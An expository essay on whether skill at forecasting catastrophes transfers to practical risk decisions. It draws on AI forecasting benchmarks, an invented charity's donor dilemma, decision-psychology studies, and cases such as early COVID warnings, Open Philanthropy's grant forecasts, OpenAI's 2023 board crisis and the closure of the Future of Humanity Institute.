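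Some of the later steps also require different knowledge. Whether people could regain control of a dangerous AI system depends partly on how governments and armies react, and AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting that. Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected it to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far. Forecasting AI's capabilities therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from forecasting its effects on the world.

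*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments about AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, but describes extending this approach to distant questions as an unsolved problem. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would strengthen the experts' record on AI progress but would not test judgments about what such systems do to humanity.

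### AI forecasting systems

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions, which gives researchers a new way to study whether forecasting skill transfers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench combines questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. A system built by Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

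Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at .994 with the prices it had been given. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

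The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems forecast at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the people were more accurate. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Metaculus, −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

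These systems may have become good forecasters without having good broader judgment. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks their judgment is generally worse than people's because they haven't learned from living how things tend to go, but that they make up for it by doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems. If he is right, an excellent forecasting record can come mainly from thorough research, and a board that saw only the record could mistake it for evidence of the kind of judgment that makes someone suspicious of a charming donor.

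Researchers are now asking how quickly the systems' accuracy declines as questions become less standard. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes three harder kinds of question. Conditional questions ask what is likely if something else happens, and the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these. Causal questions ask what difference an action would make. For example, charities that turn down large grants may rarely close, but perhaps only because the charities that refuse have plenty of money. A poor charity needs to know what refusing would do to it. The third kind concerns AI progress, and here the systems have made the same mistake as people. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

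The institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to study causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to measure the decision's effect. In the similar experiment with a city-building game, all 24 AI models greatly overestimated the chance of rare disasters, so success on ordinary questions evidently doesn't guarantee success on questions about rare events.

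Such experiments test the correlation claim much faster than a tournament can. Researchers can give dozens of AI systems thousands of ordinary, conditional, causal and rare-event questions, and check whether the same systems rank highest on each kind. If the rankings changed completely, that would be a warning against treating a good record on short-term questions as a sign of skill at distant or practical ones, but not proof, because people may carry skill over in ways that these systems don't. In the games, the systems also get a complete and honest description of the situation, which a dishonest donor would not provide.

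## What sound decisions need beyond good forecasts

Forecasters in tournaments answer written questions and aren't expected to act on their answers. A practical risk decision has at least six steps: noticing that there is a question, getting information that others may hide, estimating the risk, weighing the stakes, acting in time, and persuading others to go along. Forecasting skill helps directly with estimating and partly with weighing. The example of an invented charity shows why it helps much less with the other steps.

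### One donor, six steps

The charity has 15 staff and spends $2 million a year on pandemic research. A property developer provides $1.5 million of that in quarterly payments. The director used to forecast catastrophes and was very good at it. In March the developer's payment arrives eleven days late, from a company that nobody at the charity has heard of.

Somebody has to notice that the payment might matter before skill at answering questions can help. The bookkeeper sees the payment but just records it, because the amount is right, and the director sees only a monthly total, so nobody has asked a question about it yet.

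The bookkeeper happens to mention the payment at lunch, and the director asks the developer about it. The developer says his accountants have changed banks. Better information is harder to get. Several suppliers are suing him, and his former finance manager has signed a confidentiality agreement. Good forecasters are used to looking for evidence against their own view, which should help, but persuading a nervous former employee to talk is more a journalist's skill.

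The director is best at estimating. If 8% of such companies fail in a given year, and failing companies are four times as likely as sound ones to pay late, then a late payment raises the odds of failure from 8:92 to 32:92, or a chance of about 26% (32/124). Someone who couldn't combine these figures might have panicked or ignored the late payment, but the figures come from knowing about property companies.

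The director then has to weigh the stakes. Building up six months of reserves would mean cancelling a project worth $150,000. If the developer fails and there are no reserves, the charity will close, which the director counts as a loss of $1.5 million. Assuming reserves would prevent that loss, they are worth having if the chance of failure is above

150,000 / 1,500,000 = 10%.

The estimate matters here because 8% is below this threshold and 26% is above it. More precision would add little, since the charity should hold reserves at either 26% or 60%. Someone skilled with probability can supply the formula, but valuing the charity's survival takes a different kind of judgment.

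The charity must also act in time. It has to sign the project's contract by 15 April, but the developer's annual accounts don't come out until July. A tournament forecaster can wait for the accounts and revise, but a director who waits has in effect decided to go without reserves. *Detecting expertise in decision making under pressure* explains that laboratory and field research both point to the importance of recognizing patterns specific to the subject, but this director has never watched a property company fail.

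Finally, the board has to agree, which may be hard because its chair introduced the developer and the project's leader has already promised jobs to two people. The 26% estimate also means that the developer will probably survive, and the reserves will then look like a waste. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people rated decisions in medical scenarios, and they rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. A director who was right to be cautious may therefore have less influence next time.

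If the director gets each step right 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, all six go right only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). Perfect estimating would raise this to 17%, and adding perfect weighing would raise it to 24%. But failures probably cluster. A director who likes the developer may fail to notice, ask or act, which leaves even fewer cases where better estimating alone would save the charity. A standing rule can bypass some of the steps. If the charity always kept six months of reserves, it would be fairly safe even if nobody noticed the late payment.

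### Other people's problems and one's own

The director might have handled all this better if advising another charity. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) describe three experiments in which people reasoned more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. In the first, 104 students in relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. They rated how much they wanted more information, looked for a compromise and considered other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the situation might develop. Students who imagined the friend's situation scored one standard deviation higher on a measure combining these responses.

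In the second experiment, some of the 120 students thought about their own situation using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". This technique, called self-distancing, brought their scores close to those of students thinking about a friend. The third experiment used a story of betrayal with 469 adults, and people aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely about their own problems than people aged 20 to 40.

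The gap between self and other shrank from one experiment to the next, explaining about 25% of the variation in scores in the first, 12% in the second and 5% in the third. When Grossmann and Kross combined the two later experiments, they estimated that a gap of 0.15 standard deviations remained after self-distancing. The plausible range ran from −0.98 to 1.28, so self-distancing may have removed the gap or left most of it in place.

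The measure is open to question, because someone who doesn't want to compromise with their unfaithful partner may have good reasons but still scores as less wise. The events were also imaginary, and nobody checked whether wiser reasoning led to better decisions.

The explanation for the lack of an age difference may matter most for the donor decision. Earlier studies had found older people wiser about strangers' conflicts, presumably because they have seen how such conflicts usually end. Grossmann and Kross suggest that people neglect such base rates when they have details about a case, as they do with themselves and their friends. Forecasting a pandemic doesn't involve judging someone the forecaster knows, but the director has had dinner with the developer several times and may find it hard to think of him as one of the 8%.

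### Experience and the wording of risks

One might expect people who have worked with serious risks for years to weigh them more consistently. Psychologists often test consistency by asking people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for sure, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the sure option. If the same programmes are described as 400 people dying for sure, or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, most choose the gamble. Psychologists call this change of preference a framing effect.

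Valerie Reyna and three colleagues gave 30 such problems to intelligence agents, students and other adults. They report in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014) that the agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The intelligence group was a small basis for a claim about experts. Jarrett (2013) reports in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* that it had only 36 people, 16% of whom were administrative staff, compared with 63 students and 54 college-educated adults.

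A later and larger study supports a weaker claim. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) tested 648 students and 259 certified public accountants with an average of 11 years' experience. Participants chose the gamble about 71% of the time when the wording emphasized losses and 36% of the time when it emphasized gains. This framing effect was about the same size for accountants as for students. Both groups showed smaller framing effects on business problems than on disease problems, but the accountants' knowledge of business did not reduce the effect further.

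The accountants were also as inconsistent as students on a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, and under the usual rules of rational choice, removing it shouldn't change anyone's preference.

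Framing effects don't seem to come from a lack of mental ability. Students who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers showed larger ones. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, studied 86 people and found clear framing effects only in those with high working memory.

Psychologists disagree about whether framing effects are mistakes. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that "200 people are saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, so people may be responding sensibly to incomplete information. But incomplete descriptions can't fully explain the effects, because a 2026 replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, still found them with full descriptions. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, argues that experienced people reduce a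 choice to its basic meaning, such as saving some people or perhaps saving none. She links this habit to healthier outcomes, even though it produces framing effects.

If she is right, larger framing effects don't show that the agents made worse decisions at work, though they do show that experience with risk doesn't make people reason more like a textbook. Simple thinking may also protect people from fraud. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, a study of how people respond to scams, draws on earlier findings that weighing risk precisely against reward encourages people to take risks when the benefits look high and the risks negligible. A director who puts the developer's chance of failure at 2% will calculate that reserves aren't worth the cost. A director who follows the simple rule that no charity should depend on one person will build reserves anyway. That rule is safer if the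 developer is hiding something, although the calculation is better if 2% is right.

### Ethics professors

Ethics professors are a useful comparison for catastrophe researchers because both reason carefully about what people should do. To find out whether ethicists also behave better, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). The survey covered eight issues, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and answering students' emails. For some issues, Schwitzgebel and Rust could also check the answers against what the professors had done.

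Ethicists had somewhat stricter moral views. For example, 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the three groups were about equally likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. A draft of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports that ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. Their views and actions matched most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

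The email test showed how poorly some professors knew their own behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust posed as students and emailed professors. BioEdge reports that ethicists answered 62% of the messages, compared with 58% for non-philosophers. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered about 64%.

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a review of their own research, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists behave like other professors on average. This conclusion rested on one team's work, because they had led all the published quantitative studies at the time. The duties studied were also small and mostly benefited other people. A director has a much stronger personal reason to keep a charity open than an ethicist has to answer an email.

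Still, ignorance doesn't explain the ethicists' behavior, since many of them had thought about eating meat, decided it was wrong and ate it anyway. Catastrophe researchers may similarly know that an organization shouldn't rely on one donor, and even publish papers about single points of failure, while relying on a single donor themselves.

### Decision skills and life outcomes

Other research suggests that people who reason well on paper do make better decisions in their own lives. In 2007 the psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a set of six decision tasks for adults. They gave the tasks to 360 people in Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88, who also reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn, they had experienced in the past ten years. Most outcomes counted only for people who could have experienced them, so a missed flight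 counted only for those who had flown.

People with higher scores for decision-making competence reported fewer bad outcomes, even after Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff controlled for intelligence, social class and demographics (*Decision-Making Competence*, 2020). *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015), by the same three researchers, examined 41 outcomes individually and found that 33 were less common among people with above-average scores. Good decision-making seemed to do most to prevent outcomes such as eviction, foreclosure and quitting a job after a week. Oddly, high scorers were more likely to owe over $5,000 on credit cards and to have got lost while driving.

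These results partly answer the complaint that psychologists document many departures from rational rules without showing that they make anyone poorer or less healthy. But age was more strongly linked to bad outcomes than the task scores were, and poorer people tended to have both lower scores and more bad outcomes. The researchers controlled for social class only roughly, using the type of organization through which they had recruited each person. The outcomes were also self-reported, and the professors' emails show that self-reports can be inaccurate, although people probably remember a bankruptcy better than an unanswered message.

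*Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice* (Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan, 1993) is a study of who follows economists' rules for making choices. One rule is to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover. Someone who has paid $100 towards a $200 ring, and then sees the same ring elsewhere for $90, should buy the second one, because finishing paying for the first would take another $100. A charity faces the same kind of choice when it has spent two years shaping its work to please a donor it now doubts. People often break such rules. If those who follow them fare better, that is a reason to think the rules are good, although general ability might explain both. Larrick and his co-authors found that more able people were better at resisting sunk costs, and that people with relevant training were more likely to see when the rule applied and to use it.

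Decision skill also seems to last. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) compared 146 people's scores at age 19 with their scores at 30. Overall scores correlated at .50, or .33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. The table shows how stable scores were on each task.

| Task | What it tests | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
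|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Finding the option that a stated rule selects | .55 |
| Recognizing social norms | Knowing what peers consider acceptable | .29 |
| Resisting sunk costs | Ignoring money that is already lost | .18 |
| Resisting framing | Treating a 75% success rate like a 25% failure rate | .17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together | .07 |
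| Under/overconfidence | Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge | −.03 |

The last two tasks are the most like forecasting, and scores on them showed almost no stability between the two ages. This may be partly because the tests were short and the researchers had revised them in between. But if calibration really does change this much, a person's good calibration in one decade is a poor predictor of their calibration in the next. Most of the links between the age-30 scores and risky behaviour, social background and thinking style also lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

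This research is closer to practical risk judgment than forecasting tournaments are, because it looks at what happened to people. It supports the view that some decision skill is general. But its participants dealt with rent, jobs and speeding tickets, and few had to judge someone who paid their salary.

### When the answer has a price

A personal stake can stop someone from acting on a good forecast. The charity should build reserves if the developer's chance of failure is above 10%, but the director also has personal consequences to consider. Raising doubts about the chair's friend will certainly bring some unpleasant months. If the director keeps quiet and the developer fails, everyone will have been fooled together, and the director will probably find another job. If the director dreads that outcome only twice as much as the unpleasant months, keeping quiet is easier unless the chance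 of failure is above 50%. A director with a good estimate of 26% may therefore say nothing, even though the charity should build reserves.

Loyalty interferes earlier, when the director should be gathering information. Asking a generous friend for audited accounts feels like an accusation, so the director accepts the story about the banks. Skill at argument may make this worse, since a clever person can think of more innocent explanations for a late payment. Dependence adds to the difficulty, because the larger the donor's share of the budget, the more the charity needs to know about him and the more it stands to lose by offending him. The FTX Future Fund was the most extreme case, since it had a single donor.

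A researcher can study distant dangers for years, asking questions such as how often pandemics happen, without an honest answer ever putting a friendship or salary at risk. Such a researcher may have excellent reasoning habits that have never been tested under that kind of pressure.

Distance also has a disadvantage, because forecasters suffer little for their mistakes. Events won't expose an extinction estimate that is ten times too high or too low, but colleagues, readers and funders react to it at once. People who worry about AI may find a low estimate complacent, while others may find a high one eccentric. A researcher who drifts towards the answer popular among their peers therefore gains approval, even if the answer is wrong.

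Some questions that seem distant are also personal. In an earlier experiment, people whose candidate had lost the 2008 US presidential election reasoned about it with more humility when they took an outsider's perspective. Extinction can be personal in the same way for someone who has built a career on one danger or on dismissing it.

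## Four other cases from communities concerned with catastrophic risk

The charity and its property developer are imaginary, but people from communities concerned with catastrophic risk have faced real decisions like the director's. FTX is the most famous case. Four others involve household preparations for a pandemic, a funder's predictions about its own grants, the dismissal of a chief executive and the slow failure of a research institute. For each, we need to know what the practical risk was, what people said or did before the outcome, how comparable outsiders did, and how much the case can show about whether skill at reasoning about catastrophes carries over.

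### Early warnings about COVID-19

In February 2020, before most governments told people to prepare for the pandemic, people had to decide for themselves whether to store food, sell shares or warn their relatives. Some rationalists were among those who acted early. They belong to a mostly online community that is devoted to better reasoning, overlaps with effective altruism and has long worried about AI.

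*Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), an essay dated 27 February, compared the public mood to an experiment from the 1960s. People alone in a room that fills with smoke soon leave, but almost everyone stays if two other people in the room seem calm. Ten days earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, had asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. By Falkovich's account, most people agreed that investors should be alarmed and weren't, yet most chose to trust the markets over their own judgment. Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares and bought respirators and beans, while the others, who had reached the same estimate, did nothing.

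The writer Scott Alexander was more hesitant. In *Coronavirus* (2020), posted on 2 March, he called his own confidence very weak and asked readers not to let him overrule government agencies. He based his practical advice on Wuhan, the nearest precedent. Wuhan had kept its water and electricity, so he thought readers probably didn't need to store water or buy a generator, and that food mattered most.

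Professional pandemic researchers also gave early warning. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the biosafety team at the institute, an Oxford research group, told colleagues in early 2020 to prepare to work from home. The institute still celebrated the launch of Toby Ord's book on existential risk in person on 6 March, about two weeks before lockdown. Few staff expected to be away from the office for as long as they were.

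Others in the same circles did worse. On 4 February, a worried friend emailed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By late March, both her parents had COVID-19. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, Aaronson (2020) apologized for not warning her adequately and blamed his fear of ridicule. By his own account, he could see the exponential growth coming, so better forecasting would not have helped his friend much.

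Outsiders were less complacent than the story of the smoke suggests. *Seeing the Smoke* mentions that the World Health Organization had declared a global emergency by early February. In January, epidemiologists at Imperial College London had estimated that each case infected about 2.6 other people, and an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum used their figure. Investors had also begun to worry, and by the week of Falkovich's essay American share prices had fallen about 13% from their February peak. Anyone who sold a tenth of their shares at the peak had therefore saved about 1.3% of their portfolio. The early writers were a few weeks ahead of many officials and newspapers, and much of their advantage came from taking published warnings seriously.

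They also didn't need an accurate forecast. Falkovich noted that Chinese cases had risen by 60% a day to 17,000 by 2 February. Two more weeks at that rate would have produced about 12 million cases, but confirmed cases worldwide didn't pass 100,000 until March. Early preparation still made sense because it took little money or effort. If storing extra food takes $50 worth of a household's money and effort, and having none in a crisis would be as bad as losing $1,000, the food is worth buying whenever the probability of a crisis is above 5%.

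This is evidence that people who think about rare disasters can act sensibly on a practical risk. But a pandemic is one of the dangers they think about, so they were applying the skill to a familiar subject. It is also hard to know how many false alarms they raised, because nobody seems to have checked systematically what the same writers said about earlier outbreaks. Someone who had stocked up for every outbreak since SARS would have looked just as wise in March 2020. Buying beans also didn't require a household to uncover evidence concealed by another person or to confront a benefactor.

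### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a major funder of work on AI risk and pandemics. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, in early 2016 staff began recording numerical predictions related to their decisions. The practical risk in this case is that a grant will not achieve its purpose. For example, staff might predict a 70% chance that a grantee will have employees in two more European countries by a certain date.

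Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the record as of March 2022. This is rare direct evidence about practical forecasts by a funder of catastrophe research, because staff wrote the predictions down before they knew the results and most concerned unremarkable events.

| Status of the prediction | Number |
|---|---|
| Came true | 382 |
| Proved false | 361 |
| Due, but staff marked it "not assessed" | 115 |
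| Due, but nobody had scored it yet | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No usable end date | 57 |
| **Total** | **2,850** |

Staff were fairly well calibrated on the 743 predictions with a clear result. The main exception was events they rated above 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time. Even with only eight such predictions, a calibrated forecaster would rarely miss so many. Events rated between 70% and 80% happened a little less than 70% of the time, and events rated below 10%, with an average rating of 6%, happened 12% of the time. A straight line fitted to the calibration curve has a slope between about 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 would be perfect, so staff were probably a little overconfident in general.

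Their average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.250 for answering 50% every time. The score breaks down into the same parts as the scores of the three imaginary forecasters at the start:

0.250 (uncertainty) + 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (discrimination) = 0.217.

Miscalibration barely worsened staff's scores, but their discrimination was only 15% of the possible maximum (0.037/0.250). Their stated probabilities roughly matched how often their predictions came true, but they could not reliably tell which ones would. Prieto relays an explanation from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser: people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but discrimination requires research into each question, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

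It is hard to say whether an ordinary foundation would have done better or worse. On the same scale, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 and the Metaculus community averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their forecasts, while the staff made only one forecast per question. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money to health programmes in poor countries, is a closer comparison. It examined 198 resolved forecasts, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023, and called its score reasonable. Ranking the two funders by score would be unfair because their grants differ.

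Prieto also points out problems with the sample. The people who made predictions usually scored them too, and could have chosen easy questions or interpreted ambiguous results in their own favor. Staff often left predictions unscored until a grant came up for renewal, so the 743 scored predictions are not a random sample. If the 487 overdue predictions turned out no better than 50% guesses, the combined score would worsen to about 0.230, and the lead over guessing would shrink by two-fifths. Accuracy didn't decline on longer-range questions, but staff may have avoided the ones that looked hard.

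One of the example predictions gives an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. A staff member who makes that prediction may help decide the renewal, and so influence whether the prediction comes true. The published results also combine all the funder's causes, so they don't show whether staff who work on catastrophic risks did better or worse than those who work on chicken welfare.

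For the donor question, the biggest gap is in what the predictions were about. The published examples cover topics such as hiring, a vaccine trial, companies' pledges to stop caging hens and the renewal of a grant. None is about whether a grantee is honest or whether the funder's own source of money is secure. Open Philanthropy's form does help staff notice problems, because it includes an instruction to search their write-up for worries they could turn into predictions. But a worry missing from the write-up would not become a forecast. The funder's *Internal Forecasts* page points to no review after 2022, so there is no published sign of whether years of scoring improved anyone's discrimination.

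### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board owed its duty to the organization's mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in a brief statement that he had not been consistently candid with them. Five days later, OpenAI announced his return, and most of those directors lost their seats.

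The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI-policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever worried about the dangers of advanced AI. D'Angelo, whose background was in ordinary technology business, voted the same way, so catastrophe specialists did not make the decision alone.

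The directors faced two practical risks. Keeping a chief executive they couldn't trust might leave them unable to oversee the company, but removing him might break it up. Toner gave the board's side in an interview reported by Fortune (2024), accusing Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She also said the board had learned on Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT.

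More evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, according to Newsday. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a pattern of lying, RTÉ reported. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

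Altman disputes this. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as blaming "misunderstandings" and denying that he tried to deceive the board. Quartz (2026) adds that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and complained that the board had given him little justification. The witnesses against him were not neutral, since Sutskever and Murati had both left to start competing companies. But they had worked closely with him, and their accounts are consistent with each other.

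The directors' clearest mistake was misjudging how others would react. By the following Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Fortune (2023) reports that Sutskever also signed it and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he recalled that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience.

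The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors thought the dismissal would ease internal management problems and "did not anticipate" that it would destabilize the company. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not driven the decision. Good Morning America quotes further criticism that the directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

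One defence is that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. A board that sees an 80% chance of a smooth change of leadership should expect trouble one time in five. Keeping Altman also carried a risk, but if he had gone on withholding information, nobody would have called it a failure of the board. The review partly supports this defence. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as quoted in a comment under *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. O'Brien and Hadero report that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters the old one had acted in good faith.

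The defence works better for the decision to dismiss Altman than for the way the directors did it. We can criticize their preparation without looking at the result, because the review describes what they believed beforehand. They seem not to have properly considered the possibility of a staff revolt, rather than having judged it unlikely and accepted the risk. A warning would have given Altman time to rally support, but the directors could still have privately prepared an explanation for employees. They may also have relied on an unrepresentative sample, since they had heard from senior people with grievances, while hundreds of other employees liked Altman or at least wanted the company to survive.

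The board's judgment is hard to compare with that of outsiders. Microsoft and the employees had no advance notice, so they had nothing to forecast. Directors with more experience of company boards would probably have thought about employees and investors sooner, but few have had to dismiss a popular founder whose investors had no vote.

The case therefore doesn't fit the simple explanation that catastrophe specialists are naive about people. Bankman-Fried's backers gave a powerful man too much benefit of the doubt, whereas OpenAI's directors gathered evidence against Altman and acted on it. The directors went wrong at the last step, when they failed to persuade others to go along, and good estimates of Altman's honesty and of AI risk could not have made up for that failure.

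### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute did more than any other academic group to make human extinction a subject of research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding, and it grew to about 40 people before the pandemic. The university closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute's practical risk was losing the support of its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and its access to grants.

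In the institute's final report, Sandberg, one of its first researchers, describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million in 2018, but much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity for hiring and froze it from 2020. The faculty also froze fundraising from that year. Lead researchers and junior staff left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

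The report also admits that the institute "did not invest enough" in university politics and in its relations with the faculty, that it several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of the university, and that it kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These habits were partly deliberate, because Bostrom wanted to protect researchers from meetings and paperwork. The report lists organizational politics among the things the institute's culture de-emphasized.

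The journalist Tom Ough spoke to people on several sides for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. It describes a resignation letter from August 2021 in which the senior researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter well-meant but said that it set the institute back administratively by about a year, because it reached the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run the institute, thought it had done itself serious harm by being uncooperative. When he arrived in 2011, colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month and found that the institute could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process.

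Oxford has said much less. In a statement that Ough prints in full, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research, had decided after such consideration to close the institute, and recognized the institute's contribution. Bostrom gives a more specific reason: the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford had suspended him in 2023 over a racist email he wrote in 1996, then cleared him, but he says the university told him this played no part in the closure. The faculty chair declined to comment. In the faculty's view, the institute had grown larger than the faculty itself, employed mostly non-philosophers and ignored travel and email rules that other staff had to follow. The faculty also had to pay the bill when the institute forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card.

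Staff had foreseen the institute's end, though critics joked that an institute devoted to foresight had failed to do so. Ough's later book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) describes a 2019 brainstorm about threats to the institute's existence, in which many people named some version of "administrative headwinds". Participants voted on each other's suggestions in a shared document. One worried that too much research stayed in private documents and had no wider effect, and the same seems to have happened to the brainstorm document.

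The institute thus noticed the danger and had years to act. Its AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organization. Senior staff discussed moving the whole institute out too, or hiring a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom led the research. But they valued the connection with Oxford, and they carried out none of these plans. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

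Delay also prevented useful work on an actual catastrophe. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, had led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to warn the world about a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university could not easily accept it, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers. However good the team was at forecasting the pandemic, it could not get a contract through its own faculty, and the expansion never happened.

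The Global Priorities Institute is weaker evidence than it once seemed that better relations with its faculty would have saved Bostrom's institute. Founded at Oxford in 2018, it studied many of the same questions in a more conventional academic style, and it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy when Ough wrote in November 2024. It closed in July 2025, and its website gives no reason. The two groups may have closed for different reasons, so this doesn't clear Bostrom's management.

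Closure is also an imperfect measure of failure. The institute began with a three-year grant and lasted 19 years, and many of its former staff now work on the same problems elsewhere. Bostrom may have gained more good research by ignoring administration than he lost when the faculty lost patience. Still, the final report describes the neglect of university relations as a mistake, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings suggest that doing better might have taken little effort.

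### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases are not a fair sample. People remember them because they turned out very well or very badly or, with the grant forecasts, because a funder published its results, which is unusual. The communities concerned with catastrophic risk have run hundreds of projects and made thousands of decisions about leases, managers and budgets, and nobody has counted how many went wrong. To compare these communities with outsiders, we would need to know what share of their decisions went wrong, and the same share for similar organizations in other fields.

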